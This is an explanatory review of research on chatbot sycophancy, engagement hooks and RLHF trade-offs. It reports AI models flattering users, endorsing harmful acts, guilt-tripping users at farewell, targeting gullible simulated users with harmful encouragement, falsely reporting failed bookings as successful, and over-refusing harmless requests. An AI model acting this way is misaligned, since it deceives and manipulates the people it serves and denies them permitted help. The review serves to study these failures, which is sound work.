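For personal questions, the obvious yardstick is what other people would say. Cheng and colleagues used it to test 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and open models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. Another model sorted the replies, and the researchers calculated what they call the action endorsement rate:

$$\text{endorsement rate}=\frac{\text{explicit approvals}}{\text{explicit approvals}+\text{explicit disapprovals}}$$

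They used three collections of prompts. The first held 3,027 requests for everyday advice. The second held 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these posters were. The third held 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

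One Reddit user had hung bags of rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top human reply explained that parks don't provide bins because they want people to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable".

On average, the models sided with the user in 51% of the Reddit cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. The human rate for the Reddit posts was zero only because the researchers had picked posts that the community condemned.

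The headline figure, that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, is a gap in percentage points. The underlying counts appear in a preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) published under the same title. On the advice questions, the average model endorsed the user in 87% of the replies that took a side, and people did so in 39%, which is a gap of 48 points, or a relative increase of about 123%. Neither version of the paper explains how 48 became 49. The 49 may come from averaging the figures for the three collections (48, 51 and 47), which gives 48.7, although the third collection has no human replies to compare with.

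The endorsement rate also excludes most of the models' replies to the advice questions. Depending on the model, between 57% and 86% were neutral or only implied approval, and the researchers left these out, along with about two thirds of the human replies. If every reply is counted, the preprint's figures show that the models explicitly approved in about 25% of replies and explicitly disapproved in about 3%, compared with about 12% and 19% for people. The models approved more often, but the main difference is that they hardly ever criticised anyone. Some of the human bluntness probably comes from the source, because most of the human advice was taken from highly voted Reddit comments.

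The models ranked quite differently on the three collections. In the table, the figures for the Reddit posts come from The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, and the counts come from the preprint.

| Who replied | Everyday advice | Reddit posts judged "in the wrong" | Harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94% | 76% | 71% |
| Qwen | 83% | 79% | 22% |
| Gemini | 80% | 18% | 25% |
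| People | 39% | 0% | – |

Qwen was the most lenient of the 11 models towards the Reddit posters and the least lenient towards people who described harmful acts, so its leniency towards one group was a poor guide to its leniency towards the other.

### What approval does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas taken from Reddit. In one, a man tells his parents at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage, and she finds out. Participants read a reply that either approved of what he had done or criticised it. In the third experiment, people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight exchanges.

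The table shows the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Imagined dilemma, tone of reply varied | Imagined dilemma, stated source varied | Live chat about own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
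| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects were weaker when people discussed their own lives, as one would expect, since they already knew the story and had views about it, but they were still clear after a single conversation. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. The approving replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

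Two simple remedies did not work. Replies in a machine-like tone influenced people's judgement of themselves as much as warm ones did. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it, but they were just as likely to be swayed. Participants also seem to have had trouble noticing the bias. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that 7% of people who got approval spontaneously described the AI as objective or unbiased, as did 8% of those who got disapproval.

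The experiment shows that people move towards whatever verdict the chatbot gives, but not how much of the difference comes from approval making them more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more contrite. In the live chat, the researchers told the "non-sycophantic" chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, whatever the user described. They had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, in which either side might have a case, so some participants had presumably behaved quite well, and for them the disapproving chatbot was the misleading one.

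The quality ratings bear most directly on training, because a developer could train a reward model on ratings like these. They also roughly test Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that a preference for agreement might be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Here the preference was smallest when people rated replies about their own conflicts. This result doesn't support the conjecture, but the settings differed in too many other ways for it to count heavily against the conjecture.

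### Comparisons with an ordinary chatbot

Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies for approval. But they gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations to continue, and both models endorsed the user at rates much closer to the approving chatbot's than to the disapproving one's.

Lee (2026), in the Korean blog post *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment by Braeden Hall and William Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Each of the 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the user's thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default settings.

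People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot was close to the validating one on liking, enjoyment and mental effort. Lee gives the direction of these differences but not their size.

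Hall and Hart ask in their title whether AI encourages lax thinking or whether people's preference for validation makes AI do so, and Lee reports that they lean towards the second answer. Their experiment only partly supports this answer, because it shows that people like validation and that a default model provides something similar, but not how the model came to behave this way. It also did not measure whether people made better decisions, which is different from feeling that they had learned something.

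PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports on experiments with a similar set of chatbots, this time about politics. In the first, participants discussed gun control, while a control group chatted about owning cats and dogs. The second repeated the design with 1,019 people and other political issues. Participants tended to see the validating chatbot as unbiased, which fits the difficulty Cheng and colleagues' participants had in spotting one-sided approval.

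Some people act on this kind of advice. In a South Korean survey that Lee cites, 449 of 1,019 recent users of generative AI had used it for mental health support or counselling. Of those, 17.8% said they had followed its advice in a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey didn't measure whether the advice was sycophantic.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of sycophancy in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI began releasing on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished releasing the next day. The new version flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it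 began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback for making the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its second explanation, published on 2 May, was more detailed and more tentative. OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, which had each looked beneficial alone. It said that together they had probably weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made things worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

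OpenAI did not publish the weights of its reward signals, but a made-up example shows how adding one can tip the balance. Suppose an agreeing answer scores 0.5 lower than a correction on the primary signal and 1 point higher on users' thumbs. If thumbs make up a share $w$ of the total, the reward gap in favour of agreement is:

$$-0.5\,(1-w)+1\cdot w \;=\; 1.5w-0.5$$

At a share of 20%, agreement lowers the model's score by 0.2 points, and at 40% it raises the score by 0.1. The effect turns from negative to positive at one third, even if the primary signal and the users stay the same. A developer who checked each signal separately would find both working as intended.

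The update passed its tests for a related reason. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users also liked the update in A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. These tests measure thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, among other things, so a model that had learned to win such ratings was bound to do well. The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom thought the model felt "slightly off". They were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy, which wasn't on the list of things to look for. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the test results, released the update, and later said this was "the wrong call".

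Afterwards the company promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to treat personality and honesty problems as grounds for blocking a release, and to give weight to qualitative warnings even when A/B test results are good.

The episode is decent evidence that thumbs-up data make models sycophantic, though it is often told as proof. OpenAI could see its own training runs and had no obvious reason to blame its users' ratings wrongly. But the company called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account mentions retraining the model without the thumbs-up data to see if the problem went away. The Decoder also reports a less innocent explanation from Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, who said that sycophancy was trained in deliberately with RLHF after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities. That doesn't fit well with OpenAI's explanation that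 several harmless changes added up, although users' displeasure is the root cause in both.

### More recent results

Restoring the earlier GPT-4o undid the update but not the milder sycophancy that most chat models share. Cheng and colleagues' preprint includes counts for both GPT-4o and GPT-5, which OpenAI released a few months after the rollback. Counting all replies, GPT-5 explicitly endorsed the user in 39% of its answers to everyday advice questions, compared with 19% for GPT-4o. For statements about harmful acts, the rates were 4% for GPT-5 and 15% for GPT-4o. By this measure, GPT-5 was more sycophantic on everyday advice but less so on harmful acts, which most people would probably care about more.

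Tests of yielding now define more exactly how a model should respond when a user objects. Some yielding is reasonable, because an objection is evidence. Suppose users object three times as often to wrong answers as to right ones. After an objection, a model that was 60% sure of its answer should be only about 33% sure and should reconsider. A model that was 95% sure should still be about 86% sure and should keep its answer. Yao and colleagues measured how firmly models held their answers before the challenge, in 13 versions of open models from five families. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones, so by this standard they weren't weighing the objection at all.

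Models also sometimes give in when a user keeps repeating a false claim. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, reports on a study of seven models in which the user repeated the same false statement, such as that a square has five sides. The models affirmed it in between 0.08% and 12.3% of their responses. Some accepted the claim, rejected it and then accepted it again, so a test that presents the claim only once could easily miss the problem. A rate near zero suggests that a model will resist false claims about squares, but it is much weaker evidence that the model will do so on an obscure medical question, where it has less knowledge to rely on and the user may sound better informed.

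Models can also be made less agreeable than they are by default. Lee describes an October 2026 report on work by Lorenzo De La Rosa and Vijay Madisetti at Georgia Tech, who ran 1,280 simulated conversations between eight models and users with delusional beliefs. Telling the models not to reinforce a belief just to please the user cut the number of replies that affirmed a delusion by 73.8%, and having them also check their answers before replying brought the reduction to 77%. No real patients took part, so it is unclear how the same instruction would affect someone who is ill, or whether that person would keep using a chatbot that had it.

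## Keeping the conversation going: offers, teasers and emotional appeals

People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments wanted to return to a chatbot that approved of them, so agreeable answers can bring users back even if nobody trains for return visits. A developer can also reward long sessions and return visits directly. This can produce behaviour that doesn't involve agreement, such as a closing offer, a cliffhanger or a hurt reply to "goodbye".

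### Where the reward could come from

Ratings of single answers do little to reward a longer conversation, and a rater has no obvious reason to prefer an answer that holds something back. Raters may also be poor judges of what keeps other people talking. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) gave this and the cost of paying people to rank replies as reasons for training on users' behaviour instead.

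Usage data record whether someone sent another message, stayed for an hour or came back the next day. Developers collect these data at almost no cost, and longer use can earn them money through subscriptions, purchases and advertising. But the data don't show why a person stayed, since someone enjoying a story and someone still waiting for a straight answer both send another message.

### Chai's engagement reward

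Irvine and colleagues worked on Chai, an app with millions of daily users whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. They labelled each reply by what the user did next. In a conversation with $N$ replies, reply number $i$ received the label:

$$y_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } N-i\ge K\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $N-i$ is the number of messages the user sent after that reply, and $K$ is the number needed for the reply to count as engaging. With $K=1$, any further message is enough.

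This label would penalise the best answer to the user who wants antibiotics for flu. The plain correction is complete, so the user leaves and the reply scores 0. The teaser scores 1 if the user writes back "Yes, what is it?" The label makes more sense on an entertainment app, where another message is a fair sign that someone is enjoying the chat.

Two other labels recorded whether the user pressed a button to get a different reply and how many stars out of four the user gave the reply. The app asked for a star rating on 5% of replies.

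A small reward model learned to predict a label from the recent conversation. The chatbot, a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels, generated four candidate replies, and the app chose the one the reward model scored highest (best-of-N selection). Irvine and colleagues described reinforcement learning as a later step.

They compared three reward models with no reward model over 30 days, using separate groups of new users. The table shows the relative changes.

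| What the reward model predicted | Mean conversation length | Retry rate | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The effect on any single reply may have been modest. If users were equally likely to leave after every reply, reducing that probability by about a fifth would make conversations 23.6% longer.

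Predicting continued conversation lengthened sessions the most but increased retention the least. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the ranking is less certain than it looks. Still, it suggests that people return to Chai more because it gives few bad replies than because sessions are long.

Selecting replies had a considerably larger effect when the reward model was trained on more data. In shorter tests, a reward model trained on 24 million labelled replies lengthened conversations by about 50%. Star ratings were much less useful, since users gave the top mark to 84.3% of the replies they rated. A reward model that predicted the top mark lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error. Conversation length also depends on things other than wording, such as speed. Delaying each reply by one second shortened conversations by 3%.

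The Chai study is strong evidence that a developer can make users stay longer by selecting replies for engagement. It is weaker evidence about engagement hooks, because Irvine and colleagues measured how long people stayed but did not report what the winning replies had in common. The longer stays could have come from better storytelling rather than from guilt or cliffhangers.

### Models that learned to target susceptible users

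Training on users' approval can produce manipulation even when the reward does not depend on time. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from users simulated by other language models. They used a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad, and repeated the cycle of conversation, feedback and training several times.

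In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. In another, a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and users tended to react badly when told about the error. The starting model had been through safety training and rarely caused problems in either setting. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded.

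The researchers then changed the mix of therapy users so that only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and continued to give the others appropriate advice. It could tell them apart by background information in the prompt, which described some users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. It also targeted the 2% when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

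A large sensible majority of users gives little protection because, in the general theory of RLHF, the best policy weights answers by $e^{\beta r}$ separately for each prompt. If the prompt reveals what kind of user is asking, the approval of the other 98% doesn't affect the best answer for this one. Although a model would lose approval overall by encouraging everybody, it loses none by encouraging only the susceptible users.

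Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because a model usually has no information about who will rate its answer. It can learn to exploit weaknesses that raters share, but not those of a particular person. A model trained on feedback from its own users may have their earlier messages and sometimes a stored profile.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. The trained models often scored no worse on them, and any difference disappeared when 2% of users were susceptible. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by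 bringing up the weather in New York.

No real people took part, and the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. So the experiment shows what training on such feedback can do, but not how common that feedback is. It also didn't test a reward for long conversations. Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps of conversation, but it was too unstable to make the models noticeably more harmful than training over one or two steps did.

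### What engagement hooks look like

The same kind of wording can be a hook in one conversation and useful in another:

| Type | Example of a hook | When something similar would help |
|---|---|---|
| Closing offer | "Want ten more tips like these?" after a complete answer | The user needs a further step and may not know to ask for it |
| Withheld detail or cliffhanger | "But wait, there's more..." | The full answer is long and the user should choose which part to read |
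| Guilt at farewell | "You're leaving already?" | Hardly ever |
| Constant availability | "I'm always here for you" | The user has asked whether they can return to an unfinished task |

Closing offers are the hardest to judge because their value depends on what the user still needs. An appeal to guilt is easier to judge, since the user has already said the conversation is over.

### Farewells on companion apps

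Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first measured how often people say goodbye to a chatbot before leaving. Users did so in 23.2% of conversations on Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in 11.5% on Flourish, a wellness app. The share rose with the number of messages and passed half among conversations of some of the longest lengths, so the most involved users are the most likely to say goodbye.

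The researchers then studied six apps: PolyBuzz, Character.ai, Talkie, Chai, Replika and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and said goodbye. The chatbots replied to 37% of the 1,200 farewells with one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies appealed to guilt, while others suggested that the user might miss something by leaving. One chatbot said it had taken a selfie that day and asked if the user wanted to see it.

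Experiments with 3,300 American adults tested whether such replies work. Manipulative farewells increased engagement after a goodbye, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times. The increase is probably so large partly because people normally do very little after saying goodbye. The effect seemed to come from curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. A label like Chai's would therefore count an annoyed reply such as "I said I have to go" as a success.

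The same tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it. Needy or coercive wording had the strongest effect. A company that trained on messages per session would have a reason to keep such replies, but one that trained on retention after a month might not. Chai's results also suggest that different replies can score best on the two measures.

The 37% figure is for finished products rather than models. A reply on one of these apps depends on the model, the company's instructions and the character's description, which other users write on some apps. A character described as clingy will probably object when the user leaves, even if training never rewarded its model for longer conversations.

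### Hooks in general-purpose models

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to provoke manipulative behaviour. They found "user retention" in 77% of the relevant conversations on average, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. "User retention" here means trying to build a friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is, so the figure is little evidence of how often models use closing offers or cliffhangers. Because the prompts were adversarial, it also doesn't show how models behave in ordinary use.

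Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested engagement hooks more directly in *EUDAIMONIA*. They took real opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and selected casual ones that had led at least one model to break their rules for social behaviour. They also rewrote similar messages to make such failures more likely. This produced 969 prompts and 3,147 checks, about 16% of which concerned hooks. The rule on hooks covers cliffhangers, guilt, claims of constant availability, invitations to return and warmth beyond what the request called for.

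Twenty-six models answered the prompts without a system prompt. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as judge, found a hook in 49.3% of the replies checked for hooks, while GPT-5.4 found one in 79.3%. The lower figure is more believable because Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with human annotators more often. On a sample of 20 replies, it agreed with them about hooks 82.5% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed only 57.5% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. Pairs of annotators agreed with each other 95% of the time.

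Even the lower figure needs careful interpretation, because Huang and colleagues chose prompts that tend to cause trouble and their rule counts fairly harmless phrases such as "Feel free to reach out anytime". When they paraphrased some prompts without changing the meaning, 14 of 36 verdicts on hooks reversed, the highest rate for any of their rules. Some of those reversals may be random, since a model can end two replies to the same prompt differently.

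The differences between models are more informative, because every model was given the same prompts. Grok 4.7, released in September 2026, used hooks least often, with a rate more than 50 percentage points below the worst model's. Since there was no system prompt, the gap must come largely from how the companies built their models. More reasoning barely helped Claude Opus 4.6, which broke the rule on hooks in 36.3% of checks without extended reasoning and 34.1% with the largest reasoning budget.

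Hooks also appear later in conversations. Huang and colleagues searched WildChat for conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply broke no rules but a later one did. Hooks made up 126 of the 273 violations they confirmed, more than any other kind.

OpenAI has treated at least one type of hook as a fault. Its release notes for March 2026 describe a reduction in "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 Instant, the version of ChatGPT's most-used model that the company had launched on 3 March. The change shows that developers can reduce teasers without giving up conversational answers altogether, but not how the teasers arose.

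OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), promised fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and a smoother flow of conversation. Removing dead ends helps users who would otherwise get a needless refusal. But pursuing this aim too far could teach a model to end every reply with something that keeps the conversation going, such as a teaser.

### Romantic messages and very long conversations

Some of the longest conversations on record come from people who developed delusions while using chatbots. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The researchers used a language model to label each message for 28 features, such as romantic interest or a claim that the chatbot was sentient, and checked a sample by hand.

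For each message, the researchers estimated how many more would follow before the conversation ended. Conversations continued more than twice as long, on average, after a message expressing romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot had sent it. They continued over 50% longer after messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience.

The chatbot may have used romance to hold people's attention, or romance may have developed in conversations that were already long. Moore and colleagues say that these topics could "promote or result from" excessive use. Their analysis took account of a message's relative position in the conversation, but this doesn't rule out the second explanation. Halfway through a conversation of 100 messages, 50 remain, while halfway through one of ten, five remain. If romantic messages appeared only in long conversations, they would predict many further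 messages even if they had no effect on length.

Users often brought up romance themselves. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages. A model that has learned to match the user's tone, or to play along with a story, could respond this way even if training never rewarded it for keeping users online. The logs come from people who were harmed, so they can't show how often romantic talk does no harm.

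To find out whether romantic replies prolong conversations, a developer would have to randomly vary the chatbot's reply at the same point in similar conversations. That would establish an effect on users, but showing that training had aimed for this effect would also require the training records.

### Does chatting become a habit?

The best evidence against chatbots having a strong general pull on users comes from a randomised experiment. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Four weeks after the study ended, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. In the chatbot group, 14 (22%) had continued chatting at some point, compared with 40 (62%) who had continued playing in the games group.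 Only six people were still using the chatbot, while 26 were still playing the games.

Guingrich and Graziano had predicted that the chatbot would be no more habit-forming than the games, and it was less so. But the games were a fairly habit-forming comparison, because Wordle offers a new puzzle every day and many people play it out of habit. The participants had also joined a paid study rather than looked for a companion, so they may have had little need for one.

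An average like this can hide a small group who react very differently. Williams and colleagues' model behaved well with 98% of its users. If 2% of people were similarly susceptible to companion chatbots, a study with 78 people in the chatbot group at the end would probably include only one or two of them. The experiment is good evidence that companion chatbots don't make most people who try them dependent, but it can't rule out serious dependence in a few.

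### Training, system prompts and what companies say

Chai's researchers published their engagement reward, so the link between usage data and the choice of replies is documented. For the large general-purpose assistants, most of the evidence is outputs, and a hook in an output can have several causes. A system prompt that instructs a model to suggest a next step will produce closing offers whatever the model was trained on. Huang and colleagues' tests rule out system prompts as the cause of the hooks they found, but the models may have learned to produce them by imitating example answers or customer service text.

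According to Moore and colleagues, chatbot providers often say they do not optimise for time spent on their products. Outsiders can't easily check this, but even if it is true of a company, its model could still use hooks. Meta's researchers trained on heart emojis, which measured approval rather than time but correlated with whether people came back. OpenAI partly blamed its sycophantic GPT-4o update on thumbs-up data, which didn't measure time either.

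A company can also favour engagement when it decides which model to release. Suppose it trains several versions without any usage data, tries each on a group of users and releases the one with the best retention. This is best-of-N selection applied to whole models. It selects for engagement even though no training run rewarded engagement. A fuller company statement would therefore cover release decisions as well as training rewards.

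### Questions that deserve an answer

Discouraging all questions to reduce hooks would make chatbots worse. A user who asks "How much notice do I have to give my landlord?" can't get a reliable answer without naming a country and usually describing the contract. Asking about these first will often lead to better advice than guessing.

Ratings of single answers may discourage such questions. Suppose a guess about the missing facts is right with probability $p$, and a right answer is worth 1 to the user. Asking first leads to a right answer at a small cost in time, $c$. The user is better off with the question when:

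$$1-c \;>\; p$$

If a rater sees only the first reply, gives the question a score of $s$ and can tell whether a guess is right, the question scores higher than the guess on average only when $s>p$. With $p=0.4$, $c=0.1$ and $s=0.3$, asking is worth 0.9 to the user and guessing 0.4, but training would favour the guess. The bias towards guessing gets stronger if the rater can't check the guess, since a confident wrong answer may then get full marks.

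Sometimes a model can avoid the problem by covering the possibilities in one reply. The plain correction in the flu example does this by including advice for what to do "if your symptoms began in the last two days". Asking a question is more practical when the answer could depend on dozens of countries and many kinds of contract.

A reward for continued conversation has the opposite fault, because it reinforces any question that the user answers, whether or not the answer changes the advice. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant sometimes responded to a failed booking by asking the user for more information, as if it had not yet tried to book. Chai's label would have scored that question the same as one about the user's travel dates.

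## What happens when the pressures conflict

A reward model gives each answer a single score, so training trades the pressures off against one another. An answer can lose points for contradicting the user but still score highest because it is correct. An answer that contains an error can also score highest because it sounds confident. The outcome depends on how much each quality affects the score and on what the rater notices.

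### Scoring the flu answers

Some made-up numbers for the antibiotics example illustrate this. Suppose a rater marks each answer from 0 to 1 for freedom from error ($e$), confidence ($c$) and agreement with the user ($a$), and the score is a weighted sum:

$$r = w_e\,e + w_c\,c + w_a\,a$$

The hedge gets half a mark for agreement because it never contradicts the user. The table shows the marks and scores, with the weights listed in the order error, confidence, agreement.

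| Answer | Marks (e, c, a) | Weights (1, 1, 0.5) | Same weights, rater misses the error | Weights (3, 0.5, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain correction | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Confident assent | 0, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Evasive hedge | 1, 0, 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 4 |

With the first set of weights, the correction scores highest, with 2 against 1.5 and 1.25. A rater who has the same priorities but doesn't know that a virus causes flu gives the assent full marks for avoiding error, so it scores highest, with 2.5. The last column describes a rater who hates mistakes, dislikes seeing users contradicted and cares little about confidence. This rater chooses the hedge, although the correction would help the user more.

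A strong dislike of errors doesn't help if the rater fails to spot them. If the rater catches the error with probability $d$, the answer that agrees scores an average of $2.5-d$ with the first set of weights and $5.5-3d$ with the last. In both cases it beats every other answer when $d$ is below one half. A rater using the last set takes off three times as much for an error as one using the first, but also gives four times as much for agreement.

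Training would then widen these margins. If the three answers were equally common at first and the optimisation strength were β = 5, the model would correct the error about 90% of the time when raters catch it, and agree with the user about 92% of the time when raters miss it.

Suppose the score also includes a bonus $w$ for continuing the conversation. The correction with a teaser gets the same three marks as the plain correction, so with the first set of weights it scores $2+w$ and wins however small the bonus is. A rater might deduct something because the answer withholds the name of the medicine, and the teaser would then win only if the bonus were larger than the deduction.

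A teaser at the end of the agreeing answer would earn the same bonus, for a score of $2.5+w$ if the rater missed the error. In this simple version, the bonus affects how an answer ends, while the other weights determine what it says. Real reward models don't add up separate marks like this, and agreement may itself make people more likely to write back.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

The best-known conflict in RLHF is between helping users and avoiding harm. It resembles the conflict between correcting and hedging, since refusing is the most cautious way to respond.

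In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, creating the Anthropic dataset that Siththaranjan and colleagues later used. For the harmlessness set, crowd workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing about harm would have scored about 50%, so the two sets of judgements conflicted.

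Training one reward model on both sets largely solved this, especially for larger models, but early versions of the chat models still recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness while helpfulness still had room to improve. A reply like "I can't answer that" probably scores very well on harmful prompts and is easy to learn, whereas being helpful takes many different skills.

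The data collection method made the problem worse. Because workers picked the more harmful reply, the model learned from the comparisons what to avoid but saw few examples of an excellent response to a harmful request, such as one that explains the objection and tries to change the user's mind. Using more helpfulness prompts in training partly fixed the exaggerated caution.

In Anthropic's next method, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a model criticised and rewrote its own replies according to a short list of written principles. A model then replaced people in judging which of two replies was less harmful, while people continued to judge helpfulness. Crowd workers found the resulting chat models less harmful than earlier ones at the same level of helpfulness. The researchers had told these workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, which probably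 favoured the new method.

More recent experiments suggest that the conflict is real but its size depends on training. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that changed a model's internal activity to make refusals more likely. As the change got stronger, the model refused more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts.

In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), researchers trained Gemma-4-12B-it, an open model from Google, on the same pairs of answers with two sets of labels that differed in only 65 labels. Training on one set led to fewer refusals of harmless requests than training on the other, with no detectable difference in refusals of toxic ones. The test only counted refusals, so it doesn't show whether the answers were useful or safe.

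Other studies changed the reward or the timing of safety measures. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) scores models from 0 to 1 on a combination of resisting attacks and complying with harmless requests. A small model scored 0.892 when the reward depended only on the outcome, and 0.930 when training also encouraged it to explore harmful reasoning before giving a safe answer. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that models complied with more harmless requests if safety measures began earlier in pretraining. These improvements suggest that the two goals are not strictly opposed.

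### Warmth against accuracy

Training a model to be warm can make it less accurate, even though a warm tone need not change the facts in an answer. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, using GPT-4o and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to show more empathy, informality and validation, while keeping the meaning and the facts the same. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies. Before and after this training, they tested each model on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

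The warm models made more mistakes on all four kinds of question. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. It also depended on what else the user had written:

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
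| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and then agrees that it is flat. On plain questions, the error rate rose by 7.4 points on average. The abstract gives a larger increase of 10 to 30 points, which probably refers to particular models or to the harder conditions.

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran a control. They trained three of the models on the same conversations, rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The cold models also made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the conditions. This is good evidence that warmth, or something closely tied to it in the rewritten text, caused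 most of the warm models' additional errors.

Other checks support this. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on one of them. They also refused about as many harmful requests. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0. A developer who ran only the standard tests could easily have missed this increase.

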